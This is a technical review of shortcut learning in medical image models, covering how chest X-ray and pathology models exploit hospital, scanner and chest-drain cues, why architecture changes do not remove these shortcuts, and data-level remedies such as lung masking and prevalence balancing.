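Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models already trained to match medical images with text, without training them further. To test for pneumothorax, they used each model to score an X-ray's similarity to the phrases "Chest Pneumothorax" and "Chest No Findings", then converted the two scores into a probability.

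The models were first tested on MIMIC-CXR, where the AUC for pneumothorax was 0.88 for MedCLIP and MedImageInsight, 0.80 for CheXzero, 0.72 for BioViL, 0.66 for BioViL-T and 0.45 for CXR-CLIP. They were then compared on NIH films with and without chest drains, as other researchers had done with convolutional networks.

For this comparison, they used the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). A random ranking gets an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, so the score is hard to compare between groups with different prevalence. The researchers therefore adjusted it:

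adjusted AUPRC = 1 − log(AUPRC) / log(prevalence)

This gives 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. At a prevalence of 4%, for example, an AUPRC of 0.20 becomes 0.5.

Five of the six models scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher on films with drains. The exception was CXR-CLIP, but its AUC for pneumothorax on MIMIC-CXR was no better than chance, so it had no performance to lose when the drain was absent. A small network could still predict the patient's sex from its features with an AUC of 0.97, so the weakness may lie in how CXR-CLIP matches films to these particular phrases.

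Training on reports had evidently not closed the drain gap. It might even encourage a model to learn about drains, since radiologists mention them in reports. As with the convolutional networks, the gap alone does not prove that the model used a shortcut. The evidence is also weaker because people had labelled drains only on films with pneumothorax, and the team trained a DenseNet to label the rest.

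Sourget and colleagues also showed that simple checks can miss a cue present in a model's features. When they plotted the features in two dimensions, they saw no grouping by sex, race or age. A linear classifier predicted sex from MedCLIP's features only slightly better than chance (AUC 0.59), but a network with one hidden layer reached 0.94.

### Finding a cue by its depth in the network

Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, suggest that cues can be distinguished by the layer in which they start to affect predictions. They attach small classifiers, called probes, to several layers of a trained network. Each probe averages a layer's responses over the whole image and predicts the diagnosis from the result with a single linear layer. A probe's confidence is |*f*(*x*) − 0.5|, where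 *f*(*x*) is its output, a number between 0 and 1. Confidence ranges from 0, when the output favors neither answer, to 0.5, when the output is exactly 0 or 1, whether or not the prediction is correct.

Researchers trained ResNet-18 networks on 2,914 CheXpert films to detect pneumothorax. One network was trained on the original films. The others were trained on films with an artificial cue that matched the diagnosis perfectly: faint noise over the whole image, a small square in a fixed place, or a small square that moved around. In the test films, the cue was equally common with and without pneumothorax.

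The probes became overconfident in the earliest layers with noise, but only in later layers with squares. Early layers respond to differences between neighbouring pixels. Noise changes these differences everywhere in the image, so averaging over the image is enough to detect it. Recognising a square requires combining several edges, which takes more layers.

The networks used these cues. The table shows the share of pneumothoraces detected on films where the cue agreed with the diagnosis, minus the share detected on films where it pointed the other way. A value of 1 means the cue completely determined whether the network found the disease.

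| Association of cue and diagnosis in training | Noise | Fixed square | Moving square |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue in training | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 75% | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| 85% | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| 95% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Even the weakest association had a large effect. This matters for real archives, where the presence of a scanner or a drain is rarely perfectly correlated with the diagnosis. Noise slightly affected the network even when it had never been associated with the diagnosis, probably because it hides fine detail.

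### Seventeen probes in MedCLIP

Pedersen and colleagues applied this method to MedCLIP, using real cues instead of artificial ones. The version they tested has a ResNet-50 as its image network, so the experiment tests a model trained with text, not a transformer. They froze the network, attached a probe to each of its 16 blocks and another to the final output, and trained the probes on three tasks: detecting pneumothorax in the NIH films, pneumothorax in PadChest, and an enlarged heart in PadChest.

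On the NIH films, the final probe had an AUC of 0.840 for films with drains and 0.812 for films without. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a larger gap, 0.17, for a DenseNet-121, but the two gaps aren't directly comparable because Pedersen and colleagues also divided the films without pneumothorax by whether they showed a drain. All the films in one of their groups have drains and none in the other do, so a probe that detected only drains would have an AUC of 0.5 in both. A small gap therefore can't rule out that the probe relied on drains. Comparing untreated pneumothoraces with films that show a drain but no pneumothorax would be more revealing.

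That comparison would need better labels. For films without pneumothorax, the team used the earlier study's automatic labels, which missed some visible drains. The software may also have marked drains that weren't there. It reported drains in 10,494 of the 22,931 test films without pneumothorax, or 46%, which seems far too many for a treatment most hospital patients never need.

MedCLIP's confidence on the NIH films stayed low until block 13 and then rose, most of all for films with pneumothorax. Pedersen and colleagues see this as consistent with a localised cue such as a drain, but the edge of a collapsed lung is also localised and a network would need many layers to recognise it. Confidence also rose on pneumothorax films without drains. Boland and colleagues could compare each curve with that of a network trained on clean data, but no such comparison exists for MedCLIP. The confidence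 measure also doesn't distinguish a confident "pneumothorax" from a confident "no pneumothorax".

PadChest is a better test because its films came from two makes of machine, Imaging Dynamics and Philips. In the training films, an enlarged heart was about equally common on both, but pneumothorax was nearly eight times as common on Philips films. The table shows the AUC of the final probe on the test films. The scanner-only row uses the formula applied earlier to hospitals.

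| | Enlarged heart | Pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence in training, Imaging Dynamics | 8.7% | 0.08% |
| Prevalence in training, Philips | 9.3% | 0.64% |
| AUC from scanner alone | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| AUC of probe, Imaging Dynamics films | 0.917 | 0.852 |
| AUC of probe, Philips films | 0.893 | 0.801 |
| AUC of probe, all films | 0.905 | 0.875 |

The overall AUC for an enlarged heart lies between the AUCs for the two machines, but for pneumothorax it is higher than the AUC for either machine, just as the pneumonia network of 2018 did better on two hospitals pooled than on either one. For an overall AUC of 0.875, the probe must have ranked at least 94% of pairs correctly when the film with pneumothorax came from a Philips machine and the other film did not, compared with 80% when both films came from a Philips machine.

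The confidence curves fit this explanation. For pneumothorax in PadChest, they jumped at the third block and then levelled off, as they had for artificial noise. For an enlarged heart, they stayed fairly low, rising between blocks 4 and 6 and again at block 13, and did not differ between machines.

These results suggest that the pneumothorax probe used the scanner as a cue, but only four of the 82 test films with pneumothorax came from Imaging Dynamics machines. The two machines may also have served different groups of patients. The Imaging Dynamics films have an R marker in the corner, so if the probe did recognise the machine, it may have done so from the marker. The team trained the probes on PadChest using features from MedCLIP, so the probes would have learned the shortcut, not MedCLIP itself.

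### Hospitals and scanners in large radiology models

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, who could identify a scanner's manufacturer from the features of 18 public models, also tried to identify the hospital. A linear classifier chose the right institution out of 37 for 47% of films from a US collection, while always guessing the most common institution would have been right for 20%. This is far below the near-perfect results of 2018, but the task was harder because it had 37 options instead of three, and because the institutions belonged to only three health systems and may have shared equipment.

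The researchers also compared which films had similar features in different models. For each film, they found the ten others with the closest features in one model and counted how many were also among the ten closest in another. On average, two models had fewer than one in common. Agreement varied from film to film. The collection a film came from explained 48% of this variation on its own, while the 14 recorded findings explained 10%. After adjustment for view, sex and age, the collection still explained 14% and the findings less than 1%.

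How close two films were in these models' representations also had little to do with how similar they were clinically. A radiologist chose which of two films was clinically more similar to a third, in 300 sets of three. The models' results matched the radiologist's choices 43% to 51% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A second radiologist, who judged 100 of the sets, agreed with the first on 73.

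It is less clear whether any of this harmed diagnosis. The team trained classifiers on MIMIC-CXR films, describing each film by its similarity to 1,024 reference films, and tested them on other collections. The AUC fell by 0.077 on CheXpert, 0.040 on the NIH films and 0.151 on a Vietnamese collection of children's films. It did not change significantly on PadChest, which is Spanish, or on a Vietnamese collection of adults' films. A model that depended heavily on the signature of MIMIC-CXR's Boston hospital should have done worse on PadChest too. Differences in patients and labels could explain the drops, most obviously the one on children's films.

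*Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) tested brain-scan models and found that a classifier could identify the site from the output of an untrained network. Even random filters pass on differences in contrast and noise. Identifying the scanner or hospital from a model's output therefore doesn't show that pretraining taught the model to recognise it. Testing an untrained copy of the same network would show how much of the information was there from the start, but most studies of this kind don't report that comparison.

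### Pathology models and the hospital's stain

The strongest evidence that hospital information causes errors in large pretrained models comes from pathology. Laboratories cut tissue into thin slices, stain them and scan them under a microscope. Each step varies between hospitals and affects the colour and texture of the whole image, much as a scanner signature does in radiology.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten public models on 2,000 small images of tissue. The images covered five types of cancer and five medical centres, and every type came from at least three centres. A simple classifier fitted to the features identified the centre for 93% to 99% of images and the cancer for 69% to 83%. Always guessing the most common answer would score 25% on either task. *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology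 via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026) reports accuracy above 99.9% for two of the same models, Virchow2 and UNI2-h, at telling apart the two hospitals in a breast cancer dataset.

De Jong and colleagues compared the influence of disease and hospital by taking the 50 nearest neighbours of each image and dividing the number with the same cancer by the number from the same hospital. This ratio, which they call the robustness index, was 0.74 for Phikon-v2 and above 1 only for Virchow2 (1.2), so in all the other models an image's neighbours matched its hospital more often than its cancer.

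They then looked at the mistakes of a classifier that gives each image the most common diagnosis among its nearest neighbours, and checked which centres the misleading neighbours came from. For the two cancers with images from all five centres, 20% of these neighbours would come from the same centre as the image by chance. With Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest ones did. This is evidence that the classifier used information about the centre, because those neighbours determined the wrong diagnosis.

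Logistic regression can weight individual features, so it might learn to ignore the hospital. The researchers found that it was also more likely to misdiagnose images that had been misdiagnosed because of same-centre neighbours. This suggests a common cause, though some images may be hard for any classifier.

Kömen and colleagues extended the work to 20 models, 28 tissue classes and 34 medical centres, and found that all 20 models carried information about the hospital. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, describes one case in which a classifier labelled clearly malignant tissue as normal with high confidence, because the tissue came from a hospital that the classifier had learned to associate with healthy samples. The classifier made the same kind of error as the one in the 2018 pneumonia study, but its network had been pretrained on far more data.

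Larger models with more varied training data did somewhat better, as did models that had learned from images and reports together. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the preprint's robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and had a correlation of 0.69 with the amount of training data. The models also differ in design and training method, so the correlation doesn't prove that more data made them more robust.

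Scanning the same slide on several machines separates the effect of the scanner from differences between patients. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) tested five models on such scans and found that the features of four grouped by scanner instead of by specimen. The fifth, UNI, looked unaffected in a two-dimensional plot, but measurements showed that it was also sensitive to the scanner. The researchers then trained an extra layer to make the features of the same slide more similar across scanners. According to *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), this raised one model's AUC for predicting mutations in a cancer gene, EGFR, from 0.738 to 0.768 and cut the variation between scanners by more than two thirds. Sensitivity to the scanner had therefore probably been reducing the model's accuracy, although the extra training could have helped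 in other ways.

*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested models on soft-tissue tumours, which are rare and diverse, while varying the stain and scanner under controlled conditions. The large pretrained models, particularly UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN, were fairly robust to these changes, and they did best when the training set included a few slides with different staining.

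## Why changing the architecture did not remove the shortcuts

Between 2018 and 2026, researchers found traces of the hospital or scanner in convolutional networks, transformers and image–text models. There are three reasons not to expect a new design to help. The most accurate prediction on the training data uses the source of the film, every design tried so far can detect that source, and developers usually compare designs on test films from the same sources, where a network that uses the source scores higher. Each of these claims can be tested, as can the main objection, that some designs might learn the disease more easily than the hospital.

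### The most accurate prediction uses the hospital

If a share *q* of the films with a certain appearance show disease, and a network assigns each of them a disease probability *p*, the average cross-entropy loss on those films is −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *p* = *q*. The network with the lowest possible loss therefore outputs the true probability of disease given everything in the image, including any trace of the hospital.

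Bayes' rule gives that probability. Let *F* be the findings in the lungs, *H* the hospital and *D* the disease, and suppose that the findings are independent of the hospital once we know whether the patient has the disease. In other words, pneumonia looks the same at both hospitals, and so do lungs without it. Then:

log odds(*D* | *F*, *H*) = log [P(*F* | *D*) / P(*F* | no *D*)] + log [P(*D* | *H*) / P(no *D* | *H*)]

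The first term is the evidence from the lungs, and the second is the log odds of pneumonia at that hospital. In the 2018 pneumonia study, 34.2% of Mount Sinai's films and 1.2% of the NIH's were labelled pneumonia, which gives odds of 0.52 and 0.012. For the same lung evidence, the odds of pneumonia are therefore about 43 times higher for a film from Mount Sinai than for one from the NIH.

| How many times likelier the findings are with pneumonia than without | Probability at Mount Sinai | Probability at the NIH |
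|---|---|---|
| 1 (uninformative) | 34% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 72% | 6% |
| 100 | 98% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 92% |

The hospital matters most when the findings are ambiguous. This fits Compton and colleagues' observation that adding a second hospital's X-rays often made models worse at detecting pneumonia but seldom worse at detecting an enlarged heart, which is easier to see.

A model can substantially reduce its average penalty by identifying which hospital each film came from. On the Mount Sinai and NIH films together, predicting the overall pneumonia rate for every film gives an average penalty of 0.33. Predicting each hospital's own rate for its films lowers that to 0.22, without using any information about the lungs.

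If the source determines the diagnosis, as in the later COVIDx datasets, the prevalence is 0% at some sources and 100% at others. The second term is then infinite, and no finding in the lungs can outweigh it. Training also does little to teach the network about the lungs. After each film, it corrects the network's output in proportion to *p* − *y*, where *y* is 1 for disease and 0 otherwise. This difference is close to zero once the network can get the right answer from the source alone.

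D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure, because a predictor that ignores the misleading cue cannot perform best on the training data. In their example, doctors mark suspicious moles with surgical ink. A doctor may have marked a mole because of something the photograph doesn't show, so the best predictor on such photographs has to use the ink.

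### When the formula does not hold

The independence assumption is false for the real 2018 data because Mount Sinai's patients were sicker and its definition of pneumonia was looser. The first term therefore also depends on the hospital, so the best predictor may have to use the hospital to interpret the findings as well as to set the starting odds.

A difference in pneumonia prevalence between two hospitals does not prove that a network would predict better by identifying the hospital. Suppose one hospital has more pneumonia only because more of its patients have visible shadows in the lungs, and a given shadow means the same chance of pneumonia at both. Identifying the hospital would then not improve the predictions of a network that already uses the shadows.

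Zech and colleagues dealt with this problem by building cohorts from patients selected by label, which left the appearance of pneumonia at each hospital unchanged and altered only the second term. The internal AUC rose, as the formula predicts.

A doctor at a hospital with a lot of pneumonia should expect more of it, so using a hospital's prevalence isn't a mistake in itself. At a single known hospital, the second term is the same for every film, so it doesn't change their ranking or the AUC. At a new hospital, the network may use the wrong prevalence. If it treated every Indiana film as a Mount Sinai film, it would give a film with uninformative findings a 34% chance of pneumonia instead of 1%, but the ranking wouldn't change. If some films looked more like Mount Sinai's and others more like the NIH's, the second term would add noise to the ranking and lower the AUC. This may be one reason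 the harm at Indiana was harder to establish than the inflated internal scores.

### Every design tried could read the source

Rafferty and Rajan's near-perfect source classifier was a single DenseNet-161, so on its own it is little evidence about other architectures. It was weakest on CheXpert, where it recognised 90% of films.

Broader evidence comes from studies that used several architectures. Dack and Dai's AlexNet, ResNet-50 and vision transformer could all identify an image's collection from the lungs alone. Zhang and colleagues trained five architectures to detect contrast and sharpness, and Muhumuza and Kalenzi found attention heads that focused on high-contrast corners in three transformers. *Beyond Classification* (2026), a study of transformers for medical images, suggests that transformers may also have a weakness of their own. It notes that a transformer combines its patches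 into one summary of the image, which can support a correct prediction while having little to do with the area that shows the disease.

An architecture that cannot detect which hospital an image came from may still be possible, but it would be hard to build because a hospital leaves so many traces in its images. A network that could not read text in the corner could still use the noise in the middle of the chest. Discarding fine texture everywhere would remove that noise, but also some of the signs of disease.

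### Choosing a design by its internal score

A developer might have to choose between two hypothetical designs, A and B. A uses only the lungs and has an AUC of 0.80 everywhere. B is worse at reading lungs, with an AUC of 0.74 within any one hospital, but it also recognises the hospital. AUC is the proportion of pairs, each made up of one film with pneumonia and one without, in which the model ranks the pneumonia film higher. In the pooled test of 2018, about 73% of pairs had the pneumonia film from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH, 25% had both films from the same hospital, and 2% had the pneumonia film from the NIH and the other from Mount Sinai. If B always ranks Mount Sinai films above NIH films, its pooled AUC is 0.73 + 0.25 × 0.74, or about 0.92. The developer would choose B over A because of this higher score, although A would do better at a third hospital.

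*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) avoids this by prioritizing test images in which the cue and the label conflict. It audits convolutional networks and transformers on ordinary images.

Rafferty and Rajan's results show that internal scores on chest X-rays can be very misleading. They took seven designs from the best entries in a chest X-ray competition: ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ResNeXt-101, DenseNet-161, EfficientNetV2-S and two sizes of ConvNeXt. They trained each design separately on each of the four large public collections, then tested every network on all four. Each score is an average over six labels, including "no finding".

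Internal AUCs ranged from 0.74 to 0.94. Of the 84 external AUCs, 44 were below 0.60. The table shows the results a developer would have gotten by picking the design with the best internal AUC.

| Trained on | Best design internally | Its internal AUC | Its average external AUC | Its external rank out of seven | Best design externally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | DenseNet-161 | 0.848 | 0.63 | 5th | ResNet-101 (0.71) |
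| MIMIC-CXR | EfficientNetV2-S | 0.893 | 0.57 | 5th | ConvNeXt-B (0.67) |
| ChestX-ray14 | DenseNet-161 | 0.921 | 0.63 | 5th | EfficientNetV2-S (0.70) |
| PadChest | DenseNet-161 | 0.944 | 0.68 | 2nd | ResNet-50 (0.72) |

Across the four rows, the designs with the best internal scores had an average external AUC of 0.626. The average for all seven designs was also 0.626, so the developer would have done as well by picking at random. On MIMIC-CXR, ConvNeXt-B had the lowest internal score (0.760) but the highest external AUC.

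This is good evidence that internal scores are a poor guide to external performance, but it isn't evidence that the networks learned a hospital shortcut. Each network trained on films from only one collection, so recognising the collection could not help it predict anything. The networks may still have learned shortcuts that work within one hospital, such as the machine, the ward or a chest drain, because the formula also applies to those. Differences in patients, images and labels could also have lowered the external scores.

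### Does the data matter more than the design?

Rafferty and Rajan conclude that the design of the dataset, not the architecture, is the dominant constraint. Pedersen and colleagues cite this as established.

The published external scores depended mostly on which collections supplied the training and test films, and much less on the architecture. An analysis of variance on the 84 external AUCs attributes 63% of the variation to the pair of collections and only 5% to the architecture. Average external AUCs ranged from 0.51 to 0.82 across pairs of collections, but only from 0.57 to 0.66 across architectures. The architectures also tended to fail in the same way. With cut-off scores chosen on the training collection, most flagged nearly all the films from other hospitals, both diseased and healthy.

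That leaves 32% of the variation, much more than the architecture explains on its own. Certain designs may suit certain pairs of collections, or it may be luck. Rafferty and Rajan trained each network once, with the same random seed, so we can't tell which from their results.

The networks trained on CheXpert and tested on PadChest are the clearest example. Their external AUCs ranged from 0.543 for ResNeXt-101 to 0.880 for ResNet-101, although their internal AUCs were almost the same (0.831 and 0.816). ResNet-50, which has the same design as ResNet-101 but fewer layers, scored 0.590. If ResNet-101 had an advantage on Spanish films, it should have appeared again after training on MIMIC-CXR, but there the two ResNets scored 0.841 and 0.860 on PadChest. ResNet-101's high score after training on CheXpert therefore looks more like chance than an effect of its architecture.

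Another result looks more like an effect of architecture, although it did not carry over to other training data. Among the networks trained on MIMIC-CXR, the two ConvNeXts scored 0.708 and 0.741 on ChestX-ray14, while the other five scored between 0.475 and 0.505, which is no better than guessing. Chance is unlikely to explain both high scores. After training on PadChest, however, the ConvNeXts were among the weakest designs on both CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR.

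There are other reasons to be careful with the general conclusion:

- All seven designs are convolutional, so the experiment says nothing about transformers.
- Every design had the same training settings, which may have suited some better than others. The ConvNeXts had the two lowest internal scores on all four collections.
- The labels don't match perfectly. "Lung cancer", for instance, meant a lung lesion in two collections and a mass or nodule in the other two.
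- PadChest had only 48 pneumothorax films after preparation, of which about five would be in the test set, yet pneumothorax counts for a sixth of every average score.

The labels were also often wrong. Two radiologists each reviewed 120 films from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, and agreed with the recorded label on only 49% to 59% of them. For pneumonia in CheXpert, one radiologist agreed with 35% of the labels and the other with 15%. Wrong labels are a data problem, so they support the view that data matter more than architecture, but they are a different problem from shortcuts.

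### Equal scores inside, different scores outside

D'Amour and colleagues offer an explanation for why networks that score the same on data from the training source score very differently on data from elsewhere. They call a training procedure **underspecified** if it can return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. Which of these predictors a developer gets then depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed.

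Suppose a lung shadow *L* and a marker *M* are each +1 on films with disease and −1 on films without, and a model's score is *aL* + *bM*, with *a* + *b* = 1. In training, the shadow and the marker always agree, so every choice of *a* and *b* gives the same scores. At a hospital where the markers are reversed, *M* = −*L* and the score becomes (*a* − *b*)*L*. A model with *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.4 still ranks films with disease above films without, but a model with *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.6 ranks them below. The developer could not have told from the original data which model they had.

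D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, changing only the random seed for the final stage of training. They then tested the copies on images from a type of camera that was not in the training data. The AUCs varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of images from the new camera did not explain the difference (*p* = 0.007). Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration curves for the four camera types used in training but clearly different ones for the new camera.

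A similar test on skin photographs was less conclusive. Ten copies of a network varied in their accuracy on particular skin types, but most of that variation could have been due to small samples.

The effect was larger on everyday photographs. Across 50 copies of a ResNet-50, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on ordinary images and 2.4 on pixelated ones. Pretraining on a much larger collection improved accuracy on altered images but did not remove the variation between copies. Across 30 copies of a larger network pretrained this way, the standard deviation was 0.1 points on ordinary images and 1.9 on images with altered contrast, which also differs between X-ray machines.

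In a structural failure, the best prediction has to use the source, so well-trained networks should all use it and fail in the same direction, whereas in underspecification several cues would do equally well, so networks should fail in different directions and some may not fail at all. Dhont and colleagues' source-switching experiment contains an example of each. Their four networks agreed almost completely on Valencian films, whose source had determined the diagnosis in training. On COVID-19 films from collections that none of the networks had seen, they flagged between 42% and 80%.

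Retraining each design with several random seeds would show which kind of failure explains Rafferty and Rajan's results. If the results of ten ResNet-50 models trained with different seeds varied as much as those of the seven designs, there would be no reason to credit or blame the designs for the differences.

### What a change of design can do

The dataset sets the second term in the log-odds formula, and no architecture can change it. The first term depends on how much information the network can extract from the lungs, which the architecture does affect. A network that shrinks a film to 224 by 224 pixels may lose a faint fracture or the edge of a collapsed lung. The remaining findings are then more ambiguous, so identifying the hospital helps the prediction more. Higher resolution could make the disease easier to learn. The Adelaide hip-fracture network, which analyzed the joint in close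 detail, passed the matching test that Mount Sinai's low-resolution model failed, though the Adelaide network also had more training data.

A network's design can also prevent it from using some cues. Geirhos and colleagues' small network sorted stars from moons by position, which a convolutional network could not have done. Limiting the receptive field, the area of the image that can influence one unit, might make it harder for a network to combine a marker in the corner with a shadow in the lung. But neither that nor cropping to the lungs would hide the scanner signature, because it covers the whole film.

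The strongest evidence for a lung-only design comes from a pneumothorax detector built at IBM. In *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020) first located the lungs, then tried three methods of detecting pneumothorax. They compared these methods with CheXNet on 1,962 x-rays, 195 of which showed a pneumothorax.

| Network | AUC, pneumothorax with drain | AUC, pneumothorax without drain |
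|---|---|---|
| CheXNet | 0.914 | 0.816 |
| DenseNet-121 on the film cropped to the lungs | 0.941 | 0.941 |
| Network that sees only the top and bottom of each lung | 0.946 | 0.878 |
| U-Net that outlines the pneumothorax | 0.919 | 0.927 |

The lung-cropped network and the U-Net showed no meaningful gap in performance between treated and untreated patients. Architecture can't fully explain this, because the lung-cropped network is the same 121-layer DenseNet as CheXNet. It differed from CheXNet in its crop, training data and labels. Graf and colleagues trained it on 25,173 films from their own collection, with labels from report sentences that people had checked. The U-Net learned from outlines of the collapsed area, and a drain does not help a model draw those outlines.

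The network given the smallest part of the film had the largest gap of the three, possibly because drains often end near the top of the lung. Giving a network less of the film therefore does not automatically make it safer. However, only 39 of the pneumothorax films had no drain. A standard approximation gives margins of error of about 0.05 for the AUC of 0.941 and 0.07 for the AUC of 0.878, so the difference between these two designs may be due to chance.

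### Convolutional networks against transformers

A direct test of the architecture's effect would be to train a convolutional network and a transformer on the same medical images, with a known shortcut in them, and measure how much each used it. Such experiments are hard to find. Zhang and colleagues included a Swin transformer, but the cue was the only thing it could learn. Boland and colleagues planted cues in medical images and tested several designs, all convolutional.

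Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) compared only transformers in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*. They trained a simple classifier to detect pneumothorax on the features of each of eight large pretrained models, six medical and two general. They also trained a smaller transformer, SegFormer, from scratch. The study used the same 4,758 films for all nine models, and half of the films showed a pneumothorax.

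Drains appeared in 74% of the films with pneumothorax and 11% of those without, so sorting the films by drain alone would give an AUC of 0.81. Seeing a drain multiplies the odds of pneumothorax by 6.6, and seeing none divides them by 3.4. Drains were slightly more common with the smallest pneumothoraces (77%), which are the hardest to see, than with the largest (71%), perhaps because the treatment had already worked.

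The classifiers built on frozen models had AUCs from 0.870 to 0.964, and SegFormer had 0.89. Li and colleagues compared small pneumothoraces with and without drains and concluded that the pretrained models used drains as a shortcut. Untreated cases may be harder for other reasons, which is a common weakness of such comparisons. Still, the models ranged from 87 million to 428 million parameters and were trained in quite different ways, some on images alone, some on images with text and one with disease labels.

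The same models did much worse when they had to outline the pneumothorax. The frozen models scored between 0.22 and 0.43 for overlap with the correct outline, where 1 is perfect. SegFormer, with no pretraining, reached 0.48, and the best pretrained model matched it only after further training. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the shortcut stops working when a model has to locate the pneumothorax, though outlining is also a harder task.

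Architecture did seem to matter in a study of rectal cancer. *Swin transformers are robust to distribution and concept drift* (2024) compares two convolutional networks and two transformers, all starting from ImageNet weights and trained to find tumours in the same endoscopy images. It reports that the Swin transformer was robust to changes in the data. But those changes did not involve a known shortcut, so we can't tell from this result whether Swin ignored misleading cues or only handled unfamiliar images better.

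Cleaner comparisons exist for ordinary photographs. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (Ghosal, Ming and Li, 2022) used pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds, usually waterbirds over water and landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. The table gives the accuracy of a transformer and a convolutional network of similar size (22 and 24 million parameters) on the worst group, meaning the combination of bird and background that each model classified least accurately.

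| Pretraining | Transformer | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21k (12.8 million images) | 85.5% | 75.1% |
| ImageNet-1k (1.3 million images) | 46.7% | 63.5% |

The transformer was 10 points better after the larger pretraining and 17 points worse after the smaller one. Changing the pretraining made a 39-point difference to the transformer, more than changing the architecture did in either row, although the two transformers also differed in how their training images were altered. Restricting the transformer's attention to nearby patches made it less robust, which is evidence against the idea that a narrower view makes a network more robust.

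Ghosal and colleagues think large-scale pretraining helps a transformer learn from the few images in which the shortcut does not match the label. When such images were scarce, the transformers still made many errors. The standard COVID-19 datasets had no such images, because no source supplied both positive and negative films, so this advantage would not have helped there.

Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, found the opposite order. They added a small white square to images of digits, clothes and other objects, in a different position for each class. Transformers relied on the square most and convolutional networks least. The cue probably influenced this order, because only the square's position indicated the class, and convolutional networks are relatively bad at using position. A scanner signature, which has no position, might produce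 a different order. Higher learning rates, which move the parameters further at each training step, made all the designs rely more on the square.

Pretraining data can also change which cues a network uses on medical images. *Source Matters* (2024) adds confounders to the training data and compares networks pretrained on everyday photographs with networks pretrained on RadImageNet, a collection of radiology images. The RadImageNet networks generally relied less on the confounders, including the patient's sex. They were also less affected by noise in CT scans, but on X-rays they used noise about as much as the networks pretrained on photographs.

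## Changes to data and training that were tried instead

Recognising the hospital helps a network only if the hospital is correlated with the label in the training data. Several groups therefore kept standard networks and changed the films, the mix of patients or the training penalty.

### Cropping and masking the film

In *Artificial Intelligence applied to chest X-Ray images* (2020), Arias-Londoño, Gómez-García and colleagues trained a variant of COVID-Net on three versions of the same collection of 8,573 COVID-19 films and about 74,000 others.

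| Version of the films | Accuracy, three classes | F1 score for COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole film | About 96% | 0.93 |
| Cropped to a square around the lungs | About 89% | 0.81 |
| Cropped, with everything outside the lungs blacked out | 91.5% | 0.79 |

(The first two accuracies follow from the published recall for each class, because the printed overall figures duplicate other entries in the same table.)

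The group preferred the masked version, despite its lower scores, because its saliency maps highlighted the lungs. But the mask hides most of the rest of the image, so the maps could highlight little else. The test films also came from the same sources as the training films, so there was no external test. Only one small source, with 188 films, supplied both COVID-19 patients and controls. The 91.5% score may therefore still depend a good deal on the model recognizing which source a film came from.

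Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, tested how well models could identify which collection a film came from. Masking everything outside the lungs lowered the F1 score for this task from 0.93 to 0.78, and the best F1 score for COVID-19 from 0.94 to 0.83. Films from the RSNA contest, which supplied most of the healthy patients, were still easy to recognise (0.91).

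Teixeira and colleagues then trained networks on masked films with COVID-19 cases from Cohen's collection and tested them on cases from other collections, and vice versa. The average F1 score was 0.74 and the best AUC was 0.90. They took this as evidence that the networks recognised COVID-19 and not the source of the films. However, RSNA films appeared in both training and testing, so a network could do well by learning that RSNA films are negative. They didn't repeat the test with whole films, so the results can't show whether masking helped.

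Neither study measured a gain on external data. Dhont and colleagues did compare masked and whole films across collections, and their masked networks still performed poorly in Valencia.

Masking everything outside the lungs removes corner text and most laterality markers, but it leaves the scanner signature, the outline of the lungs and any drain or tube that crosses them. It also hides most of the heart, which a doctor would want to see.

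### Sick and healthy patients from the same place

Another approach is to collect cases and controls at the same hospitals over the same months. Zhang and colleagues did this with the Henry Ford films, and their model kept most of its performance elsewhere. Each hospital then contributes both sick and healthy patients, but the disease may still be more common at some hospitals than at others.

When prevalence is equal across hospitals, the hospital's term in the log-odds formula is the same for every film. Recognising the hospital then doesn't help the network estimate the starting odds, so training no longer encourages it. In the 2018 pneumonia study, the network trained with equal prevalence at both hospitals did about as well on films from Indiana as on test films from those two hospitals.

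Researchers can balance an existing collection by discarding films or repeating them, but both methods can have serious drawbacks. To bring Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate down to the NIH's by discarding pneumonia films, they would have to keep only about 340 of 14,515. To bring the NIH's rate up to Mount Sinai's, they would have to show the network each NIH pneumonia film about 43 times, which adds no new patients and encourages memorisation. If a source has no healthy patients, as in the later COVIDx datasets, there are no healthy films to repeat.

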